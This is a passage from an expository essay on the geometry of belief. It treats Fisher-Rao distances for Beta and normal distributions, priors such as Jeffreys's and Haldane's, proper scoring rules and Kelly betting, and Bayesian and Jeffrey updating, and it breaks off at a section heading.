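Le Brigant and colleagues also prove that the Beta family has negative curvature everywhere, so straightest paths from a common point spread apart faster than on a flat plane. Because the curvature is negative and the space is complete and has no holes, exactly one straightest path joins any two members of the family, and it is the shortest path. Their results also cover the Dirichlet distributions, which extend the Beta family to more than two outcomes.

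Le Brigant and Puechmorel (2019), in *The Fisher-Rao geometry of beta distributions*, show that the line α = β is a straightest path, so its length between two points is the distance between them. The distances in the table rely on this result. Le Brigant and colleagues know of no closed formula for straightest paths in general, but a computer can trace them numerically.

Because the curvature is negative, any group of Beta distributions also has a unique average, the member of the family with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. For the agents with Beta(2, 2) and Beta(1001, 1001), the average is about Beta(42, 42). An agent who started from a uniform distribution would reach that belief after 41 heads and 41 tails. Averaging the parameters instead would give Beta(501.5, 501.5), which corresponds to 1,001 tosses.

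The curvature tends to 0 as α and β both shrink to 0, and to −1/2 as both grow. Le Brigant and colleagues conjectured that it never falls below −1/2. Qi (2026), in *Convexity of a ratio function involving polygamma functions*, proves that the curvature falls steadily from 0 towards −1/2 along the line α = β, but the conjecture remains open for α ≠ β. The distance to certainty is infinite whether or not the conjecture is true.

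### The normal family

Normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, behave in the same way. For a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, Costa, Santos and Strapasson (2014), in *Fisher information distance*, give the metric as

ds² = (dμ² + 2dσ²)/σ².

Two normal distributions with the same mean are √2 |ln(σ₂/σ₁)| apart. This distance grows without limit as either standard deviation shrinks to zero, so certainty about the quantity is infinitely far away.

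As the sample grows, the geometry of the Beta family approaches that of the normal family. For large t, Beta(t, t) is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/(2√(2t)). Doubling t divides the standard deviation by √2, and the formula for normal distributions gives a distance of √2 ln √2 = 0.49, the same as before. The curvature of the Beta family approaches −1/2, which is the curvature of the normal family everywhere.

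Kullback-Leibler divergence also treats certainty about a continuous quantity differently from certainty about a yes-or-no event. For two normal distributions with the same mean, it is

ln(σ₂/σ₁) + σ₁²/(2σ₂²) − 1/2,

with the average taken under the distribution whose standard deviation is σ₁. This is infinite in the limit when either standard deviation tends to zero. An agent who becomes certain of a yes-or-no event from credence 1/2 gains only ln 2 nats, but learning the exact value of a continuous quantity would take an infinite amount of information.

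### Paths outside the family

The distance is infinite only because every point of the path must stay inside the family. Mielke (2025), in *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances*, stresses that each set of distributions has its own Fisher-Rao distance, because the set determines which paths are allowed. A larger set allows more paths, so the distance between two distributions can only stay the same or shrink.

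If the path may pass through any probability distribution on the chances from 0 to 1, the distance between densities f and g is

2 arccos ∫ √(f(p) g(p)) dp,

which is never more than π. On this measure, the agents who saw two tosses and 2,000 tosses are 2.55 apart instead of 4.48. Itoh and Satoh (2017), in *Geometric mean of probability measures and geodesics of Fisher information metric*, derive the same formula for positive continuous densities and describe the shortest path. Each point on it is a mixture of the two end distributions and a third whose density is proportional to √(fg). Halfway between the two agents, the mixture is 39% Beta(2, 2), 39% Beta(1001, 1001) and 22% Beta(501.5, 501.5). An agent might hold such a belief after an unreliable report of a long series of tosses, but could not reach it from a Beta distribution by counting tosses.

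Certainty that the chance is exactly one half is a finite distance away on this measure, but the distance does not show an agent's progress towards it. A distribution that puts all its credence on a single chance has no overlap with any density, so the integral is zero and the distance is π. The distance is π from Beta(1, 1), and it is still π after 2,000 tosses have brought the agent to Beta(1001, 1001).

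Optimal transport, which measures how far credence has to move along the scale of chances, does reflect progress towards certainty. The usual version takes the square root of the average squared distance moved. For a belief centred on one half, the distance to certainty that the chance is one half is therefore the standard deviation, which is 0.289 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.011 for Beta(1001, 1001).

Caraffa (2026), in *A Transport-Based Geometry of Belief-Cost*, starts from optimal transport but also postulates that each nat of knowledge should correspond to the same length everywhere. For normal distributions with a fixed mean, the resulting distance is proportional to |ln(σ₂/σ₁)|, so certainty is again infinitely distant. Caraffa presents both transport and the uniform length per nat as choices that a reader could reject. The paper also describes certainty as infinitely distant under the Fisher-Rao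 metric, which is true within the normal family but not when paths may pass through any distribution.

### Priors that spread credence by length

A metric on the Bernoulli line can also supply a prior, the distribution an agent holds before seeing any tosses. The simplest rule gives each stretch of the line a credence proportional to its length. Under the Fisher metric, this rule produces the density that Cerquides's analyst held, 1/(π√(p(1−p))), which is Beta(1/2, 1/2), Jeffreys's prior for an unknown chance. *Choosing a Prior* gives the general rule, which makes the density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, and notes that relabelling the parameters doesn't change the prior. Jeffreys's prior gives credence 0.064 to chances above 0.99, compared with 0.01 under the uniform prior.

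Applying the same rule to log-odds length gives a density proportional to 1/(p(1−p)). Statisticians call this Haldane's prior, after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. It is "improper" because its total weight is infinite, so it cannot be scaled to total 1. It has the form of a Beta density with α = β = 0, and updating produces a proper Beta distribution once the agent has seen at least one head and one tail.

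The three priors give these credences in heads on the next toss, with limits for Haldane's prior where no tail has occurred:

| Prior | After one head | After ten heads | After ten heads and one tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.846 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.75 | 0.955 | 0.875 |
| Haldane, limit of Beta(t, t) as t shrinks to 0 | tends to 1 | tends to 1 | 0.909 |

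After one head, Beta(t, t) becomes Beta(t+1, t), and the credence in another head is (t+1)/(2t+1). This is 0.917 for t = 0.1 and 0.990 for t = 0.01, and it tends to 1 as t approaches 0. The scale that puts certainty infinitely far away produces the limiting prior of this family, so under that prior a single toss moves the credence to certainty.

The jump comes from the infinite length at each end of the log-odds line. Haldane's prior puts infinite weight near p = 0 and near p = 1. A head multiplies the density by p, which makes the weight near 0 finite but leaves the weight near 1 infinite. If we cut off the prior at chances of 0.01 and 0.99, its total weight is finite, and the credence in another head after one head is only 0.787. Moving the cut-offs to 0.0001 and 0.9999 includes more of the line near its ends and raises the credence to 0.891.

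### Jaynes's defence of Haldane's prior

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argues that this jump is sometimes reasonable. A chemist finds a jar of an unknown compound and has no idea whether it dissolves in water. If one small sample dissolves, the chemist concludes that all of it will. With a uniform prior, the chemist's credence after that sample would be only 2/3 that the next sample dissolves, and 2/1,002, or about 0.002, that the next thousand all dissolve.

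To derive the prior, Jaynes imagines a large population whose members have read conflicting reports and hold different credences θ in success. They all then receive the same evidence, with likelihood ratio a, which adds ln a to everyone's log-odds. Jaynes defines complete ignorance as the state in which this leaves the distribution of credences unchanged for every a. The distribution must therefore be uniform along the whole log-odds line, so its density in θ is proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)). Jaynes then "coalesces" the population into a single statistician, who uses this density as a prior for an unknown chance of success.

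After r successes in n trials, with at least one success and one failure, a statistician who started from Haldane's prior has credence r/n in another success, which is the observed frequency. The uniform prior gives (r+1)/(n+2), which Jaynes finds peculiar. One success and one failure turn Haldane's prior into the uniform distribution. Jaynes therefore recommends the uniform prior for someone who already knows that both results are physically possible, and Haldane's prior for someone who doesn't know even that.

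The derivation is less convincing when applied to chances. In the population, θ is a person's credence, and evidence moves it along the log-odds line. For a single statistician, θ is a fixed chance, and evidence changes how much credence the statistician gives to each possible value of it. The requirement that the distribution stay the same when every point moves therefore doesn't describe anything that happens when the statistician learns.

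Haldane's prior is also hard to see as ignorance. With Beta(0.01, 0.01), an agent has about 95% credence that the coin lands the same way more than 99% of the time, but no idea which way. As t shrinks, Beta(t, t) approaches certainty that every toss will have the same result, and the first toss reveals which. The limit is infinitely far from every Beta distribution, since near t = 0 a small step dt along the line α = β has length dt/t.

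That belief suits the chemist, who knows that samples of a pure compound usually behave alike, but it would be a poor description of an ordinary coin. *Choosing a Prior* points out that arguments from symmetry, maximum entropy and Fisher information are used to answer different questions and sometimes lead to different priors. Here, the symmetry Jaynes chose leads to Haldane's prior and Fisher information leads to Jeffreys's, so neither is the only possible description of ignorance.

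The chemist's inference doesn't need an improper prior either. Suppose the chemist gives credence 1/3 to "every sample dissolves", 1/3 to "no sample dissolves" and 1/3 to an unknown chance with a uniform distribution. After one sample dissolves, the credence in "every sample dissolves" is 2/3, and the credence that the next sample dissolves is 8/9. The credence that the next thousand all dissolve is also about 2/3, compared with 0.002 under the uniform prior alone. After n samples have all dissolved, the credence in "every sample dissolves" is (n+1)/(n+2), which is below 1 for every finite n.

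## What false certainty costs under scoring rules and in betting

Scoring rules grade credences by how close they are to the truth. The penalty for certainty in a falsehood is infinite under the logarithmic score and 1 under the Brier score. Each score also generates a metric on the Bernoulli line, and certainty is at a finite distance under both.

### Two proper scores

Suppose an agent has credence p in a proposition. The log score is −ln p if the proposition is true and −ln(1−p) if it is false. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, is (1−p)² if the proposition is true and p² if it is false. Lower scores are better.

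| Credence | Log, if false | Brier, if false | Log, if true | Brier, if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.908 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the probability assigned to a false statement from 0.999 to 1 adds only 0.002 to the Brier penalty but makes the log penalty infinite. If the statement is true, the same increase barely reduces either penalty.

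Both scores are strictly proper, which Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define to mean that agents minimise their expected penalty only by reporting their actual credence. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty for reporting p were 1−p if the event happened and p if it didn't. An agent with credence 0.6 would then expect a penalty of 0.6(1−p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p, and would minimise it by claiming to be certain (p = 1).

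To check that the log and Brier scores are proper, let q be the chance that the proposition is true. The expected penalties for credence p are

log: −q ln p − (1−q) ln(1−p), with slope (p−q)/(p(1−p)),

Brier: q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², with slope 2(p−q).

Both slopes are negative below p = q and positive above it, so each expected penalty is smallest at p = q. Subtracting this minimum leaves the expected excess penalty for having the wrong credence, which is D(q||p) for the log score and (p−q)² for the Brier score.

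Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose an event happens on 99% of days, and one forecaster always gives it probability 1 while another always gives it 0.8. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster's expected excess over a forecast of 0.99 is 0.0001 and the second's is 0.036. Under the log score, the excess is infinite for the first and 0.18 for the second, so the ranking reverses.

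### One weight for every penalty

We can build both scores out of simple bets. Imagine tickets that each pay 1 if the proposition is true, at every price c between 0 and 1. An agent with credence p buys the tickets that cost less than p. If the proposition is false, the agent loses the price c of each ticket bought. If it is true, the agent misses a profit of 1−c on each ticket left unbought. Let w(c) be the density of tickets at price c. The total penalties are then

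if false: ∫ c w(c) dc, taken from 0 to p,

if true: ∫ (1−c) w(c) dc, taken from p to 1.

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) shows that every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form if a perfect prediction has no penalty. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the representation to Shuford and colleagues in 1966, and a generalisation of it to Schervish in 1989.

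The Brier score has w(c) = 2, so its penalty for believing a falsehood with probability p is the integral of 2c from 0 to p, which is p². The log score has w(c) = 1/(c(1−c)), so its penalty is the integral of 1/(1−c) from 0 to p, which is −ln(1−p). An agent who is certain of a falsehood buys every ticket and loses 1 under the Brier weight, but the loss is infinite under the log weight because the density of tickets grows so fast near a price of 1.

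A score can also put all its weight on one price. Counting right and wrong answers, for example, puts it all on c = 1/2, so credences of 0.51 and 1 get the same score whether or not the event happens. Such a score can hide large differences. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) compare formulas for combining two reports about the same question. With reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the results range from 0.55 to 0.86, yet four of the formulas lead to the same decision at a threshold of 1/2.

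### The metric that a score generates

For any weight, the slope of the expected penalty is (p−q)w(p), so a small error dp in the credence has an expected cost of about ½ w(q) dp². This is half the squared length of the step under the metric

ds² = w(c) dc².

Every smooth proper score therefore generates a metric. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2007) extends this link to decision problems in general. The log score's weight is the coefficient of the Fisher metric.

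| Score | Weight w(c) | Penalty for certainty in a falsehood | Length from 1/2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Log | 1/(c(1−c)) | infinite | 1.57 |
| Boosting | 1/(c(1−c))^(3/2) | infinite | 3.71 |
| Log-odds weight | 1/(c²(1−c)²) | infinite | infinite |

(Boosting is a machine-learning method that combines many weak predictors. Its penalty for a falsehood is 2√(p/(1−p)).)

The penalty can be infinite even though the distance is finite, because the penalty is the integral of c w(c), while the distance is the integral of the square root of w(c), which grows more slowly near c = 1.

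A scoring rule can penalize false certainty more at one end of the line than at the other. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a proper score for earthquake forecasters. A forecaster with credence p in an earthquake receives 1 − p, plus ln p (which is negative) if an earthquake occurs. The weight at credence p is 1/p. A forecaster who is certain of an earthquake that doesn't come forfeits a payment of 1, while one who is certain there will be no earthquake has an infinite loss if it comes. The distance from p = 1/2 is finite at both ends, 0.59 to p = 1 and 1.41 to p = 0.

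### Why log-odds distance makes a poor score

The weight 1/(c²(1−c)²) generates log-odds distance, but the ticket formulas fail for it. The integral of c w(c) from 0 to p is infinite for every p above 0, because there are too many cheap tickets. We can still compare penalties with those of an agent whose credence is 1/2:

if false: ∫ dc/(c(1−c)²) = ln(p/(1−p)) + 1/(1−p) − 2,

if true: −∫ dc/(c²(1−c)) = −ln(p/(1−p)) + 1/p − 2,

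where both integrals run from 1/2 to p. For a credence of 0.999, the penalty is about 1,005 for a falsehood and −7.9 for a truth. For 0.9999, the values are about 10,007 and −10.2. A negative penalty is a reward, and here the reward for a true belief grows without limit as the credence approaches 1.

The rule is still strictly proper for credences between 0 and 1, because the penalty for a falsehood grows much faster than the reward for a truth. But the rule has no best possible score, and it gives an infinite reward to an agent who is certain of a truth. Reid and Williamson's construction excludes such rules by requiring the expected penalty at certainty to have a lower bound.

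If the weight grows like 1/(1−c)^m near certainty, the penalty for certainty in a falsehood is infinite when m is at least 1. The distance to certainty becomes infinite and the reward for a truth becomes unbounded only when m is at least 2. Weights that aren't pure powers can make the distance infinite while keeping the reward bounded. One example is a weight that grows like 1/((1−c)² (ln(1−c))²), for which the distance grows extremely slowly as c approaches 1.

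Convexity, another plausible requirement, rules out an infinite distance to certainty. It requires that, whatever the chance of the event, a credence midway between two others never has a higher expected penalty than the average of theirs. The log and Brier scores both meet this condition. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) proves that, for a smooth proper score, convexity limits the weight at any c above 1/2 to at most w(1/2)/(2(1−c)). Integrating the square root of this bound shows that the distance from 1/2 to certainty is at most √(w(1/2)). For the log score this limit is 2, and the actual distance is 1.57.

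### Betting on a credence

The log score also measures how fast money grows in repeated bets. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagines a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire and can still bet on them at even odds. The teams are equally matched, so these odds are fair to anyone without the wire. If the wire never errs, the gambler can stake everything on each game and double the money every time.

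Suppose instead that the wire is right with chance q, and the gambler has credence p, at least 1/2, in each report. To maximise the expected logarithm of the capital, a gambler who trusts this credence stakes a fraction 2p−1 of it. A win then multiplies the capital by 2p and a loss multiplies it by 2(1−p). Over many games, the average growth in the logarithm of the capital is

G = q ln(2p) + (1−q) ln(2(1−p)).

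Growth is greatest when p = q. Subtracting G from that maximum cancels the odds and leaves D(q||p), the growth lost. The table shows the results for a wire that is right nine times in ten.

| Credence in the report | Fraction staked | Average growth per bet | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.224 | 0.144 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.367 |
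| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | −0.228 | 0.596 |
| 1 | 1 | minus infinity | infinite |

A gambler with credence 0.999 does hardly better than one who never bets. One with credence 1 stakes everything on every game and loses it all at the first error. The chance of playing 20 games without an error is 12%.

The growth lost is the same at other odds, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) expresses the growth rate as the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the bookmaker's, minus the divergence between the true probabilities and the gambler's. The gambler therefore makes money only by being closer to the truth, by this measure, than the bookmaker. A gambler who is falsely certain is further from the truth than any bookmaker who allows for both outcomes.

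MacKay notes that the connection with the log score holds for each bet as well as on average. The logarithm of the factor by which a bet multiplies the gambler's bank is the gambler's log score minus the bookmaker's. The infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood therefore corresponds to losing the whole bank, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

This makes the penalty less arbitrary, but only for someone who reinvests. Staking everything maximises the gambler's expected capital, because a tiny chance of an enormous fortune outweighs near-certain ruin in the average. With this wire, expected capital grows by a factor of 1.8 per game. Kelly rejects that goal for a gambler who plays indefinitely, because logarithms add up over repeated bets and so obey the law of large numbers. He doesn't assume that money has a logarithmic value to the gambler. If the gambler's wife allows him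 one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings, Kelly advises betting the whole dollar on the option with the highest expected return. False certainty can then cost him at most a dollar a week, so his loss is bounded, as it is under the Brier penalty.

The gambler can also avoid ruin by holding money back, because the loss is infinite only if the gambler stakes all the capital. Someone who claims to be certain but stakes only half the capital bets the same amount as someone with credence 0.75, and with this wire the capital grows by 0.296 per bet.

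### Symmetry and locality

Philosophers also use scoring rules to measure how inaccurate a belief is, independently of any bets. The main argument for using the Brier score this way is that it satisfies symmetry, the requirement that the divergence from one set of credences to another be the same in both directions.

Lukits (2021), in *Symmetry and partial belief geometry*, quotes two versions of the defence of symmetry. The economist Reinhard Selten argues that when one of two theories is right, fairness requires the wrong one to count as equally far from the truth whichever of the two it is. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that we think of inaccuracy as a distance between an agent's credences and the ideal ones, but have no intuition about the direction in which to measure it, and that we would expect to have one if the direction mattered.

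For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is, up to scale, the only proper scoring rule whose expected excess penalty stays the same when the forecast p and the true probability q are exchanged. For a rule with weight w, this penalty is the integral of (c−q)w(c) from q to p. Exchanging p and q gives the integral of (p−c)w(c) over the same interval. If the two integrals are equal for all p and q, differentiating with respect to each endpoint shows that w(p) and w(q) both equal the average weight between them. The weight is therefore constant, which gives the Brier score, so the penalty for being certain of a falsehood is finite, as is the distance to certainty.

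With more than two outcomes, symmetry alone does not single out the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, the scores with a symmetric divergence are the "kernel scores", a large family. One of them is popular in meteorology for quantities such as temperature because it accounts for how far apart the possible values are. To get the Brier score, we must also treat all outcomes alike.

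Lukits rejects symmetry because one theory may be much stronger than the other. The log score's expected excess penalty is 0.69 for believing that a coin is fair when it always lands heads, and infinite for believing that it always lands heads when it is fair. The Brier score's is 0.25 in both cases. Selten would call the log score prejudiced, but a finite run of tosses can refute only the theory that the coin always lands heads. The two errors therefore differ, though this doesn't show that the penalty for the stronger theory has to be infinite.

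Defenders of the log score appeal instead to locality, the principle that a penalty should depend only on the probability the agent gave to what happened. Lukits illustrates it with a token that can be one of three colours. Tatum gives the colours probabilities of 0.12, 0.86 and 0.02, and Casey gives them 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. The token is the first colour. With three outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors, so it also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability. Tatum therefore has the worse Brier score, 1.51 against 1.23, despite giving the first colour the higher probability. Tatum has the better log score, 2.12 against 2.30.

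MacKay finds the Brier score rather unfair in a similar case. Lukits considers locality only weakly plausible, because we might want to reward a forecaster for being suitably unsure about the outcomes that did not occur.

For a single yes-or-no event, the probability of the actual outcome fixes the probability of the other one, so every score is local, including the Brier score. Locality therefore can't settle whether the penalty for false certainty should be infinite. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) states that the log score is essentially the only strictly local proper score when there are more than two outcomes. The argument for an infinite penalty on the Bernoulli line thus depends on wanting the same score to apply to larger sets of outcomes, much as Chentsov's argument for the Fisher metric does.

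Another reason to prefer the log score, according to MacKay, is that its total is the same whether we score several events separately or together. If a forecaster gives two independent events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of both is 0.72, and −ln 0.72 = −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8. The Brier score lacks this property.

Some philosophers want a unique score for a separate reason. James Joyce showed that for any strictly proper score, an agent whose credences break the laws of probability could adopt others that are more accurate whatever turns out to be true. Aaron Bronfman objected that an improvement under one score can be a loss under another, so the argument needs one agreed score. Pettigrew takes this to favour the Brier score, which is unique in being symmetric. Lukits replies that the log score is also unique, because it is local, and that needing a single best score is not evidence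 that one exists or that it is any particular candidate.

Statisticians often accept several scores, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to the rest. But Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson argue that none of the standard scores can fully capture what makes beliefs valuable, because the history of science is full of counterexamples to all of them.

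### Littoral compression

Lukits approaches the choice of score through geometry. He calls the expectation that beliefs near the extremes lie further apart than beliefs near the centre, other things being equal, "littoral compression". KL divergence meets this expectation, but Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is behind the Brier score, does not. Changes from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.89 to 0.99 both have a squared difference of 0.01, but their KL divergences, with the average taken under the later credence, are 0.020 and 0.081 respectively.

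This matters when an agent has to choose new credences. In Lukits's example, Sherlock Holmes has three suspects and gives a credence of 1/3 to Mr R., 1/2 to Ms S. and 1/6 to Ms T. New evidence persuades him that the probability of a male culprit is 1/2. He must now divide the other half between the two women, and one approach is to stay as close as possible to his old credences.

| | Mr R. | Ms S. | Ms T. | Euclidean distance from old credences | KL divergence from old credences |
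|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old credences | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.212 | 0.0589 |
| Option C | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 0.204 | 0.0690 |

KL divergence favours option B, which keeps the odds between Ms S. and Ms T. at 3:1. Euclidean distance favours option C, which subtracts 1/12 from each woman and changes the odds to 5:1, although Holmes has learned nothing that distinguishes them.

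Irrelevant detail can also change the Euclidean answer. Suppose Holmes divides the possibility that Ms T. is guilty into two equal parts, according to whether the pound has fallen against gold in the last day. Minimizing Euclidean distance now subtracts 1/18 from his credence in each of three possibilities instead of 1/12 from each of two, so his credence in Ms S.'s guilt becomes 0.444 instead of 0.417. Minimizing KL divergence still gives 0.375.

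Lukits nevertheless thinks that KL divergence fails too. It breaks the triangle inequality, even among the three sets of credences in this example. Its asymmetry is also hard to interpret. For the distributions P₁ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), P₂ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and P₃ = (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), D(P₁||P₃) is smaller than D(P₃||P₁), at 0.050 against 0.054, even though D(P₁||P₂) is larger than D(P₂||P₁) and D(P₂||P₃) is larger than D(P₃||P₂). This can't happen with a yes-or-no event, where moving to the more certain of two credences always has the smaller divergence.

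Lukits concludes that the mistake is to treat beliefs as vectors whose coordinates are probabilities, and proposes to represent them as points on a manifold without privileged coordinates. This is a good reason not to assume that Euclidean distance is the natural one. But it doesn't remove the problems with KL divergence, because the divergence between two distributions is the same in any coordinates. Changing coordinates can only make us less inclined to expect a divergence to behave like a distance.

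The Fisher-Rao distance doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and it meets the expectations that Lukits lists. It is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and gives a larger distance for the change from 0.89 to 0.99 (0.476) than for the change from 0.5 to 0.6 (0.201), although both are changes of 0.1. Littoral compression therefore doesn't require certainty to be infinitely far away. However, neither the Fisher-Rao distance nor its square is the expected excess penalty of any proper score, because for a yes-or-no event any symmetric expected excess penalty is proportional to the squared difference in probability.

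### Updating by Euclidean distance

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, accepted the consequence that Holmes's case illustrates. They argued that agents should minimise expected inaccuracy, measured by the Brier score, and found that this conflicts with Jeffrey's rule, the standard method for updating on uncertain evidence. Jeffrey's rule leads to option B. Their alternative adds or subtracts the same constant from the credence in every possibility within a group, and sets any credence that would become negative to zero.

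Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, objects that this procedure is irrational. Suppose you are about 95% sure that a car behind a door is blue rather than red, and you have a credence of 0.0005 in ghosts, which you consider unrelated to the car's colour. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become 99% sure that the car is red. The Euclidean rule adds 0.47 to your credence in "red car and ghosts" and 0.47 to your credence in "red car and no ghosts", so your credence in ghosts rises to about 0.47. Jeffrey's rule multiplies those two credences by the same factor and leaves your credence in ghosts at 0.0005.

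The Euclidean rule can also produce false certainty from uncertain evidence. If three possibilities have credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and the evidence raises the first to 0.8, the rule reduces the second to exactly 0, whereas multiplying it by a positive factor would always leave it above 0.

A defender of the Brier score could add a requirement to preserve the odds within each group, or use the score only to assess credences at one time. Levinstein considers both moves ad hoc. He argues against the second with an example in which Alice has the original credences about the car, Leopold has those that the Euclidean rule produces, and Jeff has those that Jeffrey's rule produces. If Alice measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, she must expect Leopold to be more accurate than Jeff, although she would adopt Jeff's credences herself if she became 99% sure that the car was red.

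In Alice's view, the expected excess penalty under the Brier score is 1.33 for Leopold and 1.77 for Jeff. The log score reverses the order. Jeff's expected excess is 4.2, and Leopold's is infinite because he gives credence 0 to a blue car in a world with ghosts, while Alice gives it about 0.0005.

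## How an agent becomes certain, and whether it can stop being certain

Unlike Bayes' rule, the Euclidean rule can reduce a credence to exactly 0 on uncertain evidence. An agent that follows Bayes' rule becomes certain of a hypothesis only by observing something that had probability 0 under the alternative. Ordinary conditionalisation then gives the agent no way to become uncertain again.

### The finite-evidence result

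Suppose an agent has a credence p in a hypothesis H, strictly between 0 and 1, and makes n observations. Let r₁ be the likelihood ratio of the first observation, r₂ the ratio of the second given the first, and so on. The agent's final odds are

p/(1−p) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

If every ratio is finite and greater than zero, so is the product, and the final credence is still strictly between 0 and 1. The observations don't have to be independent, because each ratio is conditional on the earlier observations.

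The result assumes exact arithmetic. A computer that stores p in the usual 64-bit format rounds it to exactly 1 when 1−p falls below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Seventeen observations, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, are enough to bring an agent from even odds to this point. A program that stores the log-odds instead avoids the problem, since the log-odds after those seventeen observations are only about 39.

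### One black swan

An observation that is impossible under one hypothesis violates the condition. Suppose an ornithologist gives even odds to two hypotheses, that all swans are white and that one in ten is black. Each white swan multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1/0.9, so a hundred of them raise the odds to about 37,600:1. A single black swan then reduces the odds to zero, because its probability is zero if all swans are white.

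This assumes that the observation is beyond doubt. Suppose instead that one white swan in a thousand looks black, because of oil or poor light, and that black swans always look black. A black-looking swan then has probability 0.001 under the first hypothesis and about 0.101 under the second. After a hundred white-looking swans, the first black-looking one lowers the odds only to about 373:1. A second lowers them to 3.7:1, and after a third the ornithologist thinks that some swans are probably black.

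Certainty that all swans are white is harder to reach, because it requires a finite population and an infallible inspection of every bird. If the alternative is that exactly one swan is black, an ornithologist who has seen only white swans remains uncertain until inspecting the last one, which must be black if the alternative is true.

### Certainty about the evidence

Conditionalising on evidence E always makes an agent certain of E, because the new credence in E is P(E|E) = 1. The likelihood ratio for E is infinite, since P(E|not-E) = 0.

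In Kullback-Leibler divergence, this change has a finite cost. Let P be the agent's old credences and Q any new credences with Q(E) = 1. For each possibility w in which E is true, P(w) = P(E) × P(w|E). Substituting this into the formula for the divergence gives

D(Q||P) = D(Q||P(·|E)) − ln P(E),

where P(·|E) stands for the old credences conditional on E. The first term on the right is zero if Q = P(·|E) and positive otherwise. Conditionalisation is therefore the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes the agent certain of E, and its size is −ln P(E).

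For example, suppose an agent learns that a fair die landed on an even number. Conditionalisation gives 2, 4 and 6 a credence of 1/3 each, and the divergence from the old credences is ln 2, or 0.693. Giving them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would also make the agent certain that the number is even, but the divergence would be 0.752. If we took the average under the old credences instead, every candidate would have an infinite divergence, so we couldn't choose the smallest change.

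In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that how an agent learns E can also matter. Two coins land out of sight, and a sign announces that at least one landed heads. Your credence that both did should rise from 1/4 to 1/3. If you instead see one of the coins land heads, without knowing whose it is, your credence that both did should be 1/2. In both cases you are certain that at least one coin landed heads. Yablo responds with a more flexible updating rule. The orthodox reply is that in the second case you also learn that this particular coin landed heads, and you should conditionalise on everything you learn. The KL divergence of your new credences from your old ones is consistent with that reply, since it is ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 for the sign and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the sighting.

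### Jeffrey's rule

Sometimes an observation changes a credence without making the agent certain of anything it can describe. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, gives the example of trying to make out the colour of a piece of furniture in a dimly lit room. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If the observation changes the credence in A to q, the new credence in any other proposition B is

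q × P(B|A) + (1−q) × P(B|not-A).

Suppose a chair is either brown or black, with even odds. You think that 80% of brown chairs and 30% of black chairs are oak, so your credence in oak is 0.55. A look in dim light raises your credence in "brown" to 0.7. Your credence in oak becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If you had become certain that the chair was brown, your credence in oak would have been 0.8.

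Jeffrey's rule also makes the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that gives A the required credence q. The divergence of the new credences from the old is D(q||P(A)) plus an average of the divergences within A and within not-A, both of which are zero under Jeffrey's rule. In the example, the total is D(0.7||0.5) = 0.082. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary conditionalisation and a divergence of −ln P(A).

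The rule doesn't determine q. If we treat 0.7 as the new credence whatever the old one was, a second identical look has no effect, and someone who began with a credence of 0.9 in "brown" also ends at 0.7. If we instead treat the look as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7:3, a second independent look raises the credence from 0.7 to 0.84, and the person who began at 0.9 rises to 0.95 after one look. An agent therefore has to know whether an uncertain report already reflects the agent's prior credence.

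### Whether any observation is certain

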